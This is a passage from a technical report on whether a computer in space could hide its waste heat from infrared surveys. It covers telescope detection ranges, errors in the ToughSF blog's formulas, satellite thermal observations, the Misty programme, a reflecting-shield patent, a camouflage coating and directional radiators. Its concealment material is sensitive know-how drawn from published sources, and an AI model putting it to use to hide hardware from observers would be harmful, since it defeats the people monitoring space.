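A pointed observation like this one requires knowing where to look, while a survey has to divide its time among millions of places. NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a satellite with a 40 cm telescope, made the most sensitive survey of the whole sky at 12 micrometres. It took a frame every 11 seconds and covered the sky in half a year. Wright, Eisenhardt and colleagues (2010), in *The Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE)*, put the survey's 5-sigma detection limit at 1 millijansky at 12 micrometres and 6 millijansky at 22.

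At 12 micrometres, the 1 MW computer gives about 10 microjansky from 1 AU away. This is a hundredth of the WISE detection limit, but Webb would detect it easily. A 1 GW computer would give 10 millijansky, ten times the WISE limit.

The next table gives detection ranges for a computer at 300 K, calculated here from the published limits. NEO Surveyor is a planned NASA telescope for finding asteroids by their heat, and its two figures are for the brightest and darkest skies it will search. The Webb limit uses a stricter detection threshold than the other two, 10 sigma instead of 5.

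| Telescope and limit | 1 kW | 1 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE, 1 millijansky at 12 micrometres | 0.5 million km | 15 million km (0.1 AU) | 480 million km (3.2 AU) |
| NEO Surveyor, 0.28 to 0.11 millijansky at 6 to 10 micrometres | 0.6 to 1 million km | 19 to 31 million km (0.13 to 0.21 AU) | 610 to 980 million km (4.1 to 6.5 AU) |
| Webb, 0.58 microjansky at 10 micrometres, 10,000 seconds | 18 million km | 560 million km (3.7 AU) | 18 billion km (118 AU) |

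Webb's detection ranges don't help in a blind search, because its mid-infrared camera sees so little of the sky at once. Dicken and colleagues give the camera's field of view as 74 by 113 arcseconds, so covering the sky would take about 64 million pointings. At 10,000 seconds each, that would take 20,000 years. Webb can detect a 1 MW source at 1 AU with 5-sigma confidence in about 13 seconds, but a full search with exposures that short would still take 26 years, plus the time to turn the telescope, and the computer would have moved long before it ended.

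WISE covered the sky quickly enough, but its observations at 12 micrometres ended on 29 September 2010 because it ran out of coolant, so they include nothing launched since then. The satellite searched for asteroids for about another decade at wavelengths up to about 5 micrometres, where a 300 K surface is much fainter.

NEO Surveyor will be better at detecting warm objects. It was still in preparation in October 2026, when engineers had just finished its sunshade (NASA, 2026), and the 2023 plan called for launch in September 2027. Its field of view is 7 by 1.7 degrees. According to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023), it will survey the sky on one side of the Sun in six or seven days, then the other, and return to each side after about two weeks.

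The survey will cover directions between 45 and 120 degrees from the Sun and no more than 40 degrees above or below the plane of Earth's orbit. That is about a quarter of the sky at any one time. A computer high above that plane would be outside the survey area, unless it lay in one of the small calibration fields near the poles.

These limits come from the chosen design. To detect 1 MW at 1 AU, NEO Surveyor would need to spend 550 to 3,500 times as long on each patch of sky. A mirror 2.4 to 3.9 metres wide, instead of the present 50 cm, would achieve the same without slowing the survey if the telescope kept its wide field and had a detector with many more pixels. That estimate, also calculated here, assumes the larger telescope's images would be equally sharp for its size. Such a telescope would be expensive, but smaller than Webb. Today's surveys would therefore miss a 1 MW computer at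 1 AU, but a future survey might detect it.

### ToughSF's two range formulas

The blog ToughSF, one of the main sources for the claim that stealth in space is possible, has published two ways of calculating these distances. In 2016 ToughSF used

range = √(0.07958 × waste heat / sensitivity)

The constant is 1/(4π), so the formula is the inverse-square law with a fixed minimum detectable flux. The post gives a detection range of 32.5 AU for a ship with 300 MW of waste heat, and 44 to 52 million km for the same ship drifting with its engines off and shedding 25 to 35 kW.

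Those results do not follow from the stated sensitivity of 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square metre, which gives about 10 AU for the first case and 14 to 17 million km for the second. The published numbers are correct only for a sensor ten times more sensitive, at 10⁻¹⁸. There is a larger error in the same post's table of distances at which an observer could detect a flat radiator turned nearly edge-on. Every entry is a thousand times too low by the post's own formula. At one degree from edge-on, with the engine running, the range should be about 130 million km, but the table gives 130,000 km. ToughSF cites these low figures as evidence that turning a radiator edge-on is extremely effective.

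The 2016 formula also ignores wavelength and the sky. This causes little error for a surface near room temperature, because the assumed sensitivities are reasonable. The WISE limit corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts per square metre of total heat from a 300 K source, and the Webb limit to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. ToughSF's two values lie between them. The formula fails for a 30 K radiator, which is almost invisible to these telescopes.

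In 2018 ToughSF called the earlier method unreliable and replaced it. The new formula was meant to include the background:

range = √[(radiance × object's area × mirror area) / (field of view × sky brightness × 10)]

Radiance is the power the object emits per square metre per steradian in the sensor's band, and the 10 is a safety margin. For a human body at 310 K and a telescope two metres wide, the post gives a detection range of 277,000 km, less than the distance to the Moon. WISE provides a quick check. Its mirror was a fifth as wide, but its published limit implies that it could have detected the same body at about 580,000 km if the body stayed still against the stars.

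The new formula has five faults, and they push in different directions:

- Its units do not match. The mirror's area multiplies the object's light but not the sky's, as if the mirror collected only one of them. This makes the range too long for any mirror larger than one square metre. If the formula included the area in both places it would cancel, and a bigger telescope would see no farther than a small one, which shows that the comparison itself is wrong.
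- It treats the whole brightness of the sky as noise, when only the random variation matters. This makes the range much too short. ToughSF argues that observers cannot subtract the background because they might remove the ship with it. But they can measure the sky just beside an object, or compare images taken before and after it moves.
- It leaves out sunlit dust. The sky brightness of 10 nanowatts per square metre per steradian comes from a chart of sources other than the dust. At 10 micrometres the dust is about 450 times brighter, so the omission makes the range too long.
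- It counts all the sky in a field one arcminute (60 arcseconds) square. A two-metre telescope blurs a point over about 5 square arcseconds, so the formula includes some 700 times too much sky and makes the range too short.
- It allows one second per exposure, on the grounds that ships move fast. This also makes the range too short.

The table below corrects these one at a time for the human body. This report's calculation uses the dust brightness from Rigby and colleagues and assumes a telescope that loses no light.

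| Correction | Effect on range | New range |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | | 277,000 km |
| Repeat the sum with the stated inputs | divide by 1.8 | 155,000 km |
| Apply mirror area to the sky as well | divide by 1.8 | 87,000 km |
| Add sunlit dust | divide by 21 | 4,100 km |
| Count only the patch of sky around the object | multiply by 27 | 110,000 km |
| Compare the signal with the sky's variation | multiply by 15 | 1.7 million km |
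| Expose for 10,000 seconds | multiply by 10 | 17 million km |

The arithmetic error in the first correction is a factor of almost exactly the square root of π, which suggests that someone used a surface's total emission instead of its radiance. Overall, the 2018 formula understates the range by a factor of about six for a one-second exposure and about sixty for a long one. The simpler 2016 method is more accurate for warm objects. The 2018 post also uses its formula to calculate the short detection ranges of its cold ship designs, so those ranges need recalculating too.

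### Why asteroids go unseen

J. Clarke objected on Usenet that astronomers had not yet found all the asteroids. GTOM later raised the same objection on Physics Forums, in *How far could we detect a rocket in space?*, citing the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. By the formulas on Atomic Rockets, a body at 200 K should have been visible from millions of kilometres away, but nobody saw the meteor coming.

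Another participant replied, much as Schilling had, that present-day Earth has few observation satellites, while Atomic Rockets assumes a civilisation with huge numbers of them. The state of asteroid searches supports this. According to Mainzer and colleagues, two programmes with telescopes one to two metres wide make most discoveries of near-Earth asteroids. Both work in visible light, so they rely on reflected sunlight, and many asteroids are nearly as dark as coal. The Chelyabinsk object also approached from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground cannot search.

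Asteroid searches are still a useful measure of how well people watch the solar system today. A black sphere at 300 K is 26 metres across if it radiates 1 MW, 140 metres if it radiates 28 MW, and about 830 metres if it radiates 1 GW. Mainzer and colleagues estimate that astronomers had found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide by about 2011, but perhaps only 40% of those over 140 metres by 2023. So present surveys would have a fair chance of missing a computer that radiated tens of megawatts, if it were about as dark as an asteroid and nobody had watched its launch.

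Coverage will improve as infrared searches begin. In the project's models, NEO Surveyor brings the total found to more than 80% of potentially hazardous asteroids above 140 metres within five years. The objection is accurate about current coverage, but that coverage is weak evidence of what heat detection can do.

### Motion, stacking and false alarms

A faint object is harder to detect if it moves, although the movement also makes it easier to recognise. A computer 1 AU away that moves sideways at 30 km per second crosses 0.04 arcseconds each second. After about 20 seconds it would leave the small circle in which Webb measures a point source, and within 45 minutes it would leave the camera's whole field. The 10,000-second limit therefore applies to slower objects, or to objects the telescope can follow because the operators already know their paths.

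When WISE's software combined exposures, it aligned them on the stars and discarded whatever changed between them, including fast-moving objects. Finding asteroids required separate software. Without combining exposures, the detection limit at 12 micrometres rises to roughly 2.3 millijansky, but a 1 GW computer at 1 AU would still be brighter than that.

Astronomers can instead shift each image to follow the object before adding the images together. The stars then smear out and the moving object builds up into a point. If they don't know its motion, a computer tries many speeds and directions, a method called synthetic tracking. This was too slow for routine use until graphics processors became widely available.

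In *JWST sighting of decameter main-belt asteroids and view on meteorite sources* (2025), Burdanov, de Wit and colleagues searched for moving objects in 93.5 hours of Webb images that other astronomers had taken to study the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1. They found 8 known asteroids and 139 unknown ones, at distances of 0.9 to 3 AU and with diameters down to about 10 metres. They tested the method by adding artificial moving points to the images, and the software recovered all of those at 1.5 microjansky or brighter and half of those at 0.5.

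Seen from about 2.9 AU away, a 1 MW computer at 300 K would have a flux density of 1.5 microjansky at 15 micrometres, the wavelength of those images. If one had drifted through the field at an asteroid's pace, the search would almost certainly have detected it, even though nobody had pointed Webb there to look for one. But the field was tiny, so catching one would have taken luck. The asteroids also stayed in view for at most eight hours, too short to determine their orbits. Burdanov and colleagues could estimate each distance only to within 0.2 or 0.3 AU, by comparing the object's motion with that of known asteroids. Without further observations, an observer who detected a computer this way would soon lose it.

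A larger search also produces more false alarms. Random noise exceeds 5 sigma about once in 3.5 million measurements. A sky map with pixels 3 arcseconds wide, like NEO Surveyor's, has about 60 billion pixels, so noise alone would create around 17,000 false detections per pass. Lowering the threshold to 4 sigma would extend the range by only 12% and raise the number to nearly two million. (These figures are calculated here for ideal noise, and real detectors add flaws and cosmic-ray hits.)

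The NEO Surveyor project plans to observe each patch of sky four times over six to nine hours and use software to look for detections that line up as one moving object. Another program will reject artefacts, and people will check a sample of the results. The project expects to report candidates within 72 hours on average. For a particularly interesting object, the telescope can stop surveying and take up to about twenty times as many exposures, which would lower its detection limit by a factor of four or five.

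Most genuine detections will be asteroids. Near the plane of the planets' orbits, main-belt objects will typically outnumber near-Earth ones by a thousand to one in these images. A telescope built to find asteroids would at first record a computer as another asteroid, but further observations can correct such a mistake. For example, an object in a distant orbit around Earth, catalogued as J002E3, turned out to be the third stage of the rocket that launched Apollo 12.

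## Observations and tests of real satellites

Astronomers and military observers have measured the heat of real satellites since the 1980s, and a few engineers have tried to suppress it. Nearly all of these satellites orbit Earth, at distances of hundreds to tens of thousands of kilometres, so detecting them takes far less sensitivity than detecting a computer 1 AU away. Identifying the source of the heat has usually been harder than detecting it.

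### Checking a ban on reactors in orbit

In the 1980s the Soviet Union flew small nuclear reactors on its RORSATs, satellites that tracked ships by radar, and the United States was designing a much larger reactor called the SP-100. In *Space Reactor Arms Control*, Primack, Abrams and colleagues (1989) urged the two countries to restrict orbital reactors before testing and deploying a new generation. In *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space*, the physicist David Hafemeister asked whether existing telescopes could check compliance by detecting the reactors' heat.

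The sensitivity of military surveillance systems was secret, so Hafemeister used unclassified figures for the US Air Force's optical station, 3,000 metres up a volcano on Maui, Hawaii. Assuming that secret systems were better, Hafemeister treated the results as a lower bound. The station's largest telescope had a 1.6-metre mirror. In one second, the station could detect as little as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts per square metre at wavelengths of 8 to 13 micrometres, and 10⁻¹³ watts per square metre at 3 to 4 micrometres. The atmosphere is fairly transparent in both bands.

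Hafemeister then calculated the distance at which the light from various known heat sources would fall to those limits. The table includes two generators powered by the heat of decaying plutonium (the RTG and the larger DIPS) and a sphere with one square metre of surface, which represents a small satellite with no nuclear source.

| Source | Waste heat | Radiating temperature | Range at 8–13 micrometres | Range at 3–4 micrometres |
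|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-100, running | 2,400 kW | 800 K | 800,000 km | 600,000 km |
| SP-100, off for 20 hours | 27 kW | 270 K | 100,000 km | 6,400 km |
| DIPS | 19 kW | 330 K | 100,000 km | 12,000 km |
| RTG | 4.1 kW | 500 K | 40,000 km | 16,000 km |
| Small satellite | 0.3 kW | 270 K | 10,000 km | 700 km |

The SP-100 figure is easy to check. An 800 K surface radiates about 17% of its heat between 8 and 13 micrometres, which is 410 kW for this reactor. Spread over a sphere 800,000 km in radius, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts per square metre. Hafemeister rounds the two SP-100 ranges to about 700,000 km, or 20 times the height of geosynchronous orbit (about 36,000 km), where satellites circle in step with Earth's rotation.

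These ranges are for a signal that only equals the noise, which is a weak standard of detection. By the 5-sigma standard, the telescope would detect the SP-100 reactor at about 360,000 km in one second, which is still far beyond geosynchronous orbit. It would detect the reactor at the full 800,000 km in 25 seconds if the noise averaged out perfectly, but Hafemeister warns that it does not quite do so because the glow of the atmosphere varies.

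The SP-100 results are calculations about a reactor that had not flown. The RORSATs, however, flew with reactors that gave off 50 to 100 kW, and Hafemeister reports that the Maui station routinely detected and identified them in low orbit.

The same calculation can be applied to a computer. A surface at 300 K emits about a third of its heat between 8 and 13 micrometres, so by this report's calculation from Hafemeister's limit, the signal from a 1 MW computer would equal the Maui telescope's one-second noise at about 720,000 km, nearly twice the distance to the Moon. A 1989 telescope on the ground could therefore detect the computer in any ordinary Earth orbit, provided somebody knew where to point it. A computer powered by an SP-100 would be harder to hide than its own power consumption suggests, because the reactor turned only 4% of its heat into electricity. Supplying 100 kW for computing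 would produce another 2.4 MW of waste heat.

### Working out where the heat comes from

Measuring an object's brightness at two wavelengths can distinguish a small, hot object from a large, cool one, which a single brightness measurement cannot do. Changing an object's size or distance changes both measurements by the same factor, so their ratio depends only on temperature, as long as the surface emits about equally well at both wavelengths.

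Hafemeister's example uses narrow filters at 4 and 10 micrometres. An object at 300 K is 0.072 times as bright at 4 micrometres as at 10. At 800 K the ratio is 5.5, a 77-fold increase. Wider filters collect more light but reduce the contrast. At 800 K, the ratio between the 3–5 and 8–13 micrometre bands is only 1.9. A third filter gives a second ratio, which helps distinguish a single temperature from a mixture.

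Sunlight and internal heaters keep most of an ordinary spacecraft at 270 to 300 K, so a running SP-100, which is much hotter, would be easy to recognise. An RTG is harder to recognise because its host satellite may give off more heat than the RTG does. Hafemeister estimated that a satellite with 20 square metres of surface emits about 6 kW and one with 100 square metres emits 31 kW, compared with 4.1 kW from the RTG. At 8 to 13 micrometres, the RTG would add 69% to the smaller satellite's brightness and 14% to the larger one's. To find the RTG, an observer would have to know the satellite's area and thermal properties well enough to subtract its ordinary heat.

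At 3 to 4 micrometres, where a 270 K surface emits very little, the RTG would be 26 times as bright as the smaller satellite and 5 times as bright as the larger. These ratios leave out reflected sunlight. In *Thermal infrared characterization of spatially unresolved resident space objects*, Catsamas, Caddy and colleagues (2025) calculate that sunlight reflected from a satellite can be 27 times as bright as the heat of a 300 K surface at 3.4 micrometres, about equal to it at 4.6, and only 0.5% as bright at 12. The short-wavelength test would therefore work best while the satellite is in Earth's shadow.

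Hafemeister rated confidence in identifying a working reactor as "very high" and an isotope source as "medium". Confidence would rise if another satellite with a thermal camera passed close by and imaged the hot radiator, though the owner could turn the radiator away or cover it for a few minutes. Hafemeister also considered radiators that emit in only one direction, and melting ice to absorb a short burst of heat. Even an honest operator could cause confusion, because twenty hours after shutdown an SP-100 reactor would have cooled to 270 K and its infrared light would look like that of any other satellite.

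Reactors also emit gamma rays, which are a much harder signature to mistake than heat. Primack, Pinto and Prilutsky (1989) pointed out in *Detection of space reactors by their gamma-ray and positron emissions* that working reactors in orbit already produced a significant background for gamma-ray astronomy satellites. A computer emits no gamma rays, and its radiator would probably be near room temperature, like the rest of the spacecraft. Its heat would resemble that of a large DIPS, which Hafemeister found difficult to identify because 330 K is so close to the normal temperature of a satellite.

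A solar-powered computer is even more ambiguous, because running it adds no heat to the spacecraft as a whole. Its panels absorb the same sunlight whether the processors are working or idle. When the processors are working, some of that energy reaches the body as electricity and leaves there as heat, instead of leaving as heat from the panels.

Catsamas and colleagues model this for a spherical body one metre in radius with sun-facing panels of the same cross-section. With no power flowing, the panels are at 324 K and the body is at 234 K. When the panels send 1,000 watts to the body, the difference shrinks from 90 K to about 20 K, but by the same equations the total emission stays at 4.4 kW. From some directions, the panels' cooling and the body's warming nearly cancel, so the satellite's average temperature changes by only a few degrees. An observer would have to measure the two temperatures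 separately to tell whether the computer was running.

A telescope can detect temperature differences between parts of a satellite without being sharp enough to separate them, because the satellite's spectrum is the sum of a warmer and a cooler curve, but this takes a lot of light. In *Remotely Monitoring the Activity of Satellites from Thermal Infrared Imaging*, Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues estimate that a space telescope about the size of WISE, with eight filters, could detect a 100-degree difference at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, in as little as 10 seconds. A 10-degree difference, typical of changes in power flow, needs a ratio above 1,000 and about five minutes. Both estimates are for satellites in geosynchronous orbit and assume that the only noise comes from the random arrival of photons.

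### What telescopes have recorded

WISE was built for astronomy, but geosynchronous satellites constantly crossed its field of view. On 13 February 2010 it happened to photograph Echostar 4, a communications satellite. Catsamas and colleagues found that the satellite's signal at 12 micrometres was 1,203 times the noise in a single 8.8-second exposure.

WISE did so well partly because it was above the atmosphere, which glows at about the same temperature as a satellite. A comparison of its detection limit with the Maui figures, for exposures of about 100 seconds, shows that WISE could detect a room-temperature object some 16 times farther away with a mirror a quarter as wide. (This comparison is calculated here.)

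Identifying orbiting objects proved harder than detecting them. According to Catsamas and colleagues, the Infrared Astronomical Satellite, which surveyed the sky in 1983, detected orbiting objects 190,000 times, but analysts could match only 2,047 of those detections to catalogued objects. The Midcourse Space Experiment, a military satellite of the 1990s, measured the temperatures of working satellites, spent rockets and debris. Objects in Earth's shadow were cooler on average than those in sunlight, but the measurements could not distinguish satellites from rocket bodies.

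In *Distinguishing Active Box-Wing and Cylindrical Geostationary Satellites using IR Photometry*, Lee, Seitzer and colleagues (2017) used more than 860 WISE observations to compare 245 box-shaped satellites with solar wings and 18 drum-shaped ones. The ratio of brightness at 4.6 and 12 micrometres differed between the two designs, but the ratio at 12 and 22 micrometres, which mostly tracks temperature, did not. Later researchers could not use WISE colours to separate satellites of similar shape.

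Lee and colleagues also found that the infrared colours of working satellites overlap considerably with those of asteroids at about Earth's distance from the Sun. This is direct evidence that it is difficult to tell a warm machine from an asteroid, a problem Evill and Dietz discussed on Usenet. Warmth alone also does not show that a machine is working. *WISE IR Observations of Titan Rocket Bodies and Debris at GEO* (2017) reports repeated detections of nine dead rocket stages heated only by the Sun.

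An observer who knows the satellite can still learn something from its temperature. Catsamas and colleagues describe observations with a 3.6-metre telescope on Maui, in which ten geosynchronous satellites appeared to be 320 to 490 K. The higher values may have come from hot transmitters facing Earth. Later measurements with the same telescope put a retired satellite at 260 to 320 K, cooler than when it was in service.

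Caddy and colleagues checked a remote temperature measurement against an onboard sensor. They found more than 300 satellites and rocket bodies in the WISE archive and obtained temperature records for one communications satellite from its operator. WISE had observed it just after its front face had gone into shadow and a heater had switched on to protect the electronics. The temperature calculated from the four WISE filters agreed with the onboard sensor within the error bars, so an outsider could have inferred that the satellite still had power.

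That test covered one satellite at one moment. The researchers rescaled the temperatures to protect the operator, so readers cannot tell how large the error was in degrees. The researchers also knew what the satellite was and when its heater should come on. Caddy and colleagues list onboard computing among the activities that leave a heat signature, but they did not test for it.

More recent telescopes keep recording satellites by accident:

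- SPHEREx is a NASA telescope that maps the sky at wavelengths up to 5 micrometres. *The SPHEREx Satellite Mission* (2025) reports frequent streaks from satellites, some of them dashed because the satellite is rotating. *Satellite Streaks in HETDEX* (2026) cites a count of such trails in 73.3% of SPHEREx exposures, with an average of 2.18 per exposure. At these wavelengths, much of the light is reflected sunlight.
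- Telescopes also photograph each other. *Kete* (2025), which presents software for predicting what will cross an image, includes a WISE picture of the Chandra X-ray observatory. Another observatory crosses WISE's view between about 10 and 100 times a year.
- The South Pole Telescope, a 10-metre dish for studying the microwave background, made the first reported detection of satellites' heat at millimetre wavelengths. Foster, Chokshi and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Thermal Emission at Millimeter Wavelengths from Low-Earth Orbit Satellites*, detected the COBE satellite, which had been dead for 30 years, from 1,440 km away.

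The South Pole result matters most for concealment, because the telescope is on the ground and works at wavelengths suited to detecting cold objects. Foster and colleagues also examined 140 passes of two Indian rocket stages, 60 of them in Earth's shadow. The stages were as bright in shadow as in sunlight, as expected if the telescope was detecting their heat rather than reflected sunlight. Each detection took a few tens to hundreds of milliseconds. COBE was about half as bright as a black object of its size would have been, probably because it has a shiny aluminised shield. The telescope did not detect smaller satellites. In nearly 1,000 passes by OneWeb internet satellites, no signal rose clearly above the noise.

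A colder radiator would be easier for such a telescope to detect, as with Garrett's halos. By Foster and colleagues' formula, a spherical 1 MW computer at 300 K would have a brightness of about 0.08 jansky at a wavelength of 2 millimetres from 36,000 km away, slightly less than the noise in a single pass of the rocket stages. At 30 K, the computer would need 10,000 times the area to radiate the same power. Each square metre would emit about a tenth as much at 2 millimetres, so the total brightness would rise about 900 times, to about 75 jansky. (Both brightness figures are calculated here.) If an owner could keep a radiator that cold near Earth, it would be hidden from WISE but would be one of the brightest objects in the sky at millimetre wavelengths.

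### The Misty satellites

The best-known attempt to hide a satellite is an American programme code-named Misty. *The Wizards of Langley* (Richelson, 2002), a history of the CIA's science directorate, says that engineers there had been interested in the idea since the 1970s, and that the Reagan administration decided in 1983 to establish a stealth satellite programme to protect reconnaissance satellites from Soviet anti-satellite weapons. CIA analysts judged that Soviet radars and cameras were not very capable and would probably fail to track the satellite. Because of the secrecy, the engineers did not consult several agencies, including the Naval Research Laboratory, that had experience tracking satellites and might have been less optimistic.

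The Space Shuttle Atlantis released the first Misty on 1 March 1990. According to the spaceflight publication Supercluster, NASA suspended its rule against launching over land so that the shuttle could reach a steeply tilted orbit. That path kept the shuttle out of sight of the usual amateur satellite watchers, and only people north of the Arctic Circle could have seen the release. Within weeks, American and Soviet sources reported that the satellite had malfunctioned and would soon burn up.

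Four amateurs, Russell Eberst, Daniel Karcher and Pierre Neirinck in Europe and Ted Molczan in Canada, found the first Misty satellite in an orbit about 800 km up, tilted 65 degrees to the equator. No other American military spacecraft had a similar orbit. They also followed a series of manoeuvres and an apparent explosion, which Richelson thinks was either a trick to mislead observers or the satellite discarding unneeded parts. The amateurs lost it around November 1990. A decade later, one observer concluded from US orbital data that the satellite had been about 730 km up in May 1995. The United States launched what observers believe was a second Misty in 1999.

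Misty, which is often cited in arguments about stealth in space, is weak evidence about heat. Amateur satellite watchers look for reflected sunlight, and nobody has published an infrared measurement of the satellite. People outside the programme also don't know whether its concealment was in use when the amateurs found it, or whether Soviet trackers lost it when the amateurs did. The public record shows only that a few people with modest equipment found a stealth satellite soon after launch and then could not keep track of it.

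### A reflecting shield

On 14 March 1990, two weeks after Misty's launch, inventors working for Teledyne Industries applied for a patent on a device to hide satellites. Richelson reports that the application angered many people at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, because it hinted at what the government was interested in. The patent office granted the patent in September 1994. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, cautions that the public does not know whether Misty used anything similar.

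The patent *Satellite signature suppression shield* (Eldridge, McKechnie and Hefley, 1994) describes an inflatable cone of thin plastic film coated with gold or aluminium. In orbit, sunlight turns a powder inside the cone into gas, which inflates it. An ultraviolet lamp then hardens a resin on the inner wall, so the cone keeps its shape after the gas leaks away. The hardening also removes wrinkles, which would scatter light back towards an observer.

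The satellite sits behind the cone, whose point faces the ground. The film blocks the satellite's heat in that direction and emits little heat of its own because it reflects well. The shape matters as much as the coating, since a flat mirror facing down would reflect the warm Earth. The sides of a 40-degree cone, the angle that the inventors suggest for low orbits, deflect light from the ground by about 40 degrees into space, so an observer on the ground sees a reflection of the cold sky. From geosynchronous orbit, Earth looks so small that a blunter cone, with an angle of up to 160 degrees, would work.

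Eldridge and colleagues claim that the shield would reduce the satellite's infrared signal by a factor of 10 to 100 and its visible light by a factor of 1,000. These are design estimates, and the patent reports no test in orbit. Calculations for this report, based on Hafemeister's figures, suggest that the Maui station could detect a satellite with 20 square metres of black surface at 270 K from about 20,000 km, at 5 sigma in one second. If the shield reduced the infrared signal by a factor of 100, the range would fall to about 2,000 km. The telescope could still detect a shielded satellite passing overhead at Misty's altitude if its operators knew where to point it.

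The shield also protects in only one direction. The inventors write that it must point toward the threat, and they propose swinging it into place on an arm for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, because it might obstruct the satellite's work. The patent covers cones more than 40 feet (12 metres) across. A 1 MW computer, whose radiators would have over 2,000 square metres of surface at 300 K, would need a far larger shield, open to cold sky at the back and kept in place for years. A sensor behind the shield would have an unobstructed view of all the heat.

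### A coating that emits where the air is opaque

A more recent approach is for a satellite to emit its heat at wavelengths that the atmosphere blocks, so that ground telescopes cannot detect it. *Space-to-ground infrared camouflage with radiative heat dissipation* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coating of this kind that was built and tested at Zhejiang University in China. The coating has six layers, including zinc sulphide, germanium and nickel, and is 4.25 micrometres thick in total. Interference between the layers makes it reflect some wavelengths and absorb others, and a surface emits well only at wavelengths that it absorbs well.

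The coating emits 13% as much as a blackbody at 3 to 5 micrometres and 14% as much at 8 to 13 micrometres, two bands where the air is clear. It emits 80% as much at 13 to 25 micrometres, where carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb strongly. It also absorbs most of the sunlight in two bands near 1.7 and 2.2 micrometres, where the sky is dark enough even by day for telescopes to detect reflected light.

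To test the camouflage, Qin and colleagues fixed a sample to a model satellite outdoors and photographed it against the sky with infrared cameras. The model was warmer than 40 °C, and its uncovered surfaces read 42.2 °C in the shorter band and 45.5 °C in the longer one. The coated sample read 30.5 °C and 21.0 °C, almost the same as the sky behind it, at 30.6 °C and 20.6 °C. The cameras convert brightness into temperature, so the low readings mean the sample was dim, not cold. Bare metal fittings still made the model detectable in the reflected-sunlight bands.

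Another test showed that the coating can shed heat. Qin and colleagues put the sample and a plain nickel film in a vacuum chamber, facing a surface chilled with liquid nitrogen, and heated both with 1,200 watts per square metre. The nickel settled at 121.1 °C and the coating at 81.3 °C. In a simulation, a coated cube two metres wide that used 1 kW stayed between 4 and 32 °C in orbit. Compared with an ordinary satellite surface, its signal at the ground was about a quarter as strong in the shorter band and a sixth as strong in the longer one, which would shorten a telescope's range by a factor of 2 to 2.4.

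The outdoor match with the sky is less impressive than it looks, because the sample mostly reflected the warm air above it. A surface that emits 14% must reflect the other 86%. In orbit there is no air above the satellite, and a coated panel facing down would reflect the ground and cloud tops, which at 270 to 288 K are bright at 10 micrometres. By this report's calculation, such a panel at 32 °C would look only about 20 to 40% dimmer than a black one, not six times dimmer. Qin and colleagues' reductions are close to what the low emissivity alone would produce, which suggests that their simulation leaves out this reflected light. Slanted surfaces like those of Teledyne's cone would avoid most of the reflection.

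The air blocks only part of the band in which satellites emit heat. At high, dry sites, astronomers observe through a partly clear window near 20 micrometres. *On the Impact of Satellite Constellations on Astronomical Observations with ESO telescopes* (2020) estimates that an ordinary satellite one metre across would shine there at about 50 jansky, half its brightness near 10 micrometres. Aircraft can fly above most of the water vapour. Hafemeister noted that the Kuiper Airborne Observatory, a NASA telescope flown at 14 km, was much better than ground telescopes at wavelengths beyond 20 micrometres.

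A sensor in space has no air blocking its view, and the coating makes detection easier for it. At 300 K a coated surface radiates about 174 watts per square metre, compared with 460 for a black one, so a computer of fixed power needs about 2.6 times the radiator area. The table compares the two surfaces for 1 MW. Its values were calculated for this report from the emissivities that Qin and colleagues measured, assuming that the coating emits nothing beyond 25 micrometres, where they did not measure it.

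| 1 MW radiator at 300 K | Black surface | Coated surface |
|---|---|---|
| Radiating area | 2,200 sq m | 5,800 sq m |
| Heat at 8–13 micrometres | 320 kW | 120 kW |
| Heat at 13–25 micrometres | 370 kW | 780 kW |

The extra area limits the drop in signal in the clear atmospheric band near 10 micrometres to a factor of 2.7, and the drop in a ground telescope's range to a factor of about 1.6. The computer also becomes about twice as bright between 13 and 25 micrometres, which includes the 22-micrometre band that WISE used to survey the whole sky.

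## Directional radiators

Teledyne's cone would have hidden a satellite from below but left it visible from most other directions. A directional radiator instead uses mirrors or baffles to confine the heat to a small part of the sky and keep the rest dark. The heat leaves as fast as the machine produces it, so none builds up on board, and in principle a computer could run this way for decades.

Most discussions of directional radiators concern warships. In *Dragonflies With Railguns*, Tow (2026) imagines a gunboat that turns its cold side to the enemy during a fight lasting minutes, and thinks directional radiators would make the heat problem more manageable without solving it. A hidden computer would have to keep its beam of waste heat away from every unfriendly telescope for years.

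### The price of a beam

A bare surface radiates in every direction in front of it. Baffles (walls or slats around the surface) can block the rays that leave at a slant. Black baffles would absorb those rays, warm up and radiate the heat again, so they have to be mirrors that return the rays to the radiator. Alternatively, a flared, mirrored cone with the radiator at its narrow end turns the slanting rays forward.

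Engineers developed such cones to collect sunlight. The most efficient shape is the compound parabolic concentrator, known in its round form as a Winston cone. According to *Optical and thermal properties of compound parabolic concentrators*, it reaches the highest possible concentration for the range of angles it accepts. Giugler, Rabl and colleagues built one that concentrated sunlight tenfold, and its performance closely matched their mathematical model (*Compound Parabolic Concentrators for Solar-Thermal Power*, 1975). Light can follow the same path through a cone in either direction, so a cone that accepts light only from within 11 degrees of its axis will emit only within 11 degrees if a radiator replaces the absorber.

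Étendue, the area of a light beam multiplied by its angular spread, limits all these devices. *Étendue and the Winston–Welford Design Method*, a textbook chapter, illustrates it with a glowing sphere such as the Sun. Light leaves each point of the Sun's surface in all outward directions. At Earth's orbit, it has spread over a sphere with 46,000 times the area, but it arrives from a disc only half a degree wide. Its angular spread has shrunk by the same factor as the area has grown.

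To calculate étendue for a flat opening, allow for the fact that a surface looks narrower from the side, by a factor of cos θ at an angle θ from the perpendicular. Adding up all directions within a cone of half-angle θ gives, as in the lecture notes *A525 Lecture 06*,

étendue = A × ∫ 2π sin θ cos θ dθ = πA sin²θ

A radiator of area a emits at all angles up to 90 degrees, so its étendue is πa. If the mirrors lose no light, the étendue at the opening must be the same:

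πa = πA sin²θ

For a narrow beam, π sin²θ is almost exactly the beam's solid angle Ω, which gives

Ω ≈ πa/A

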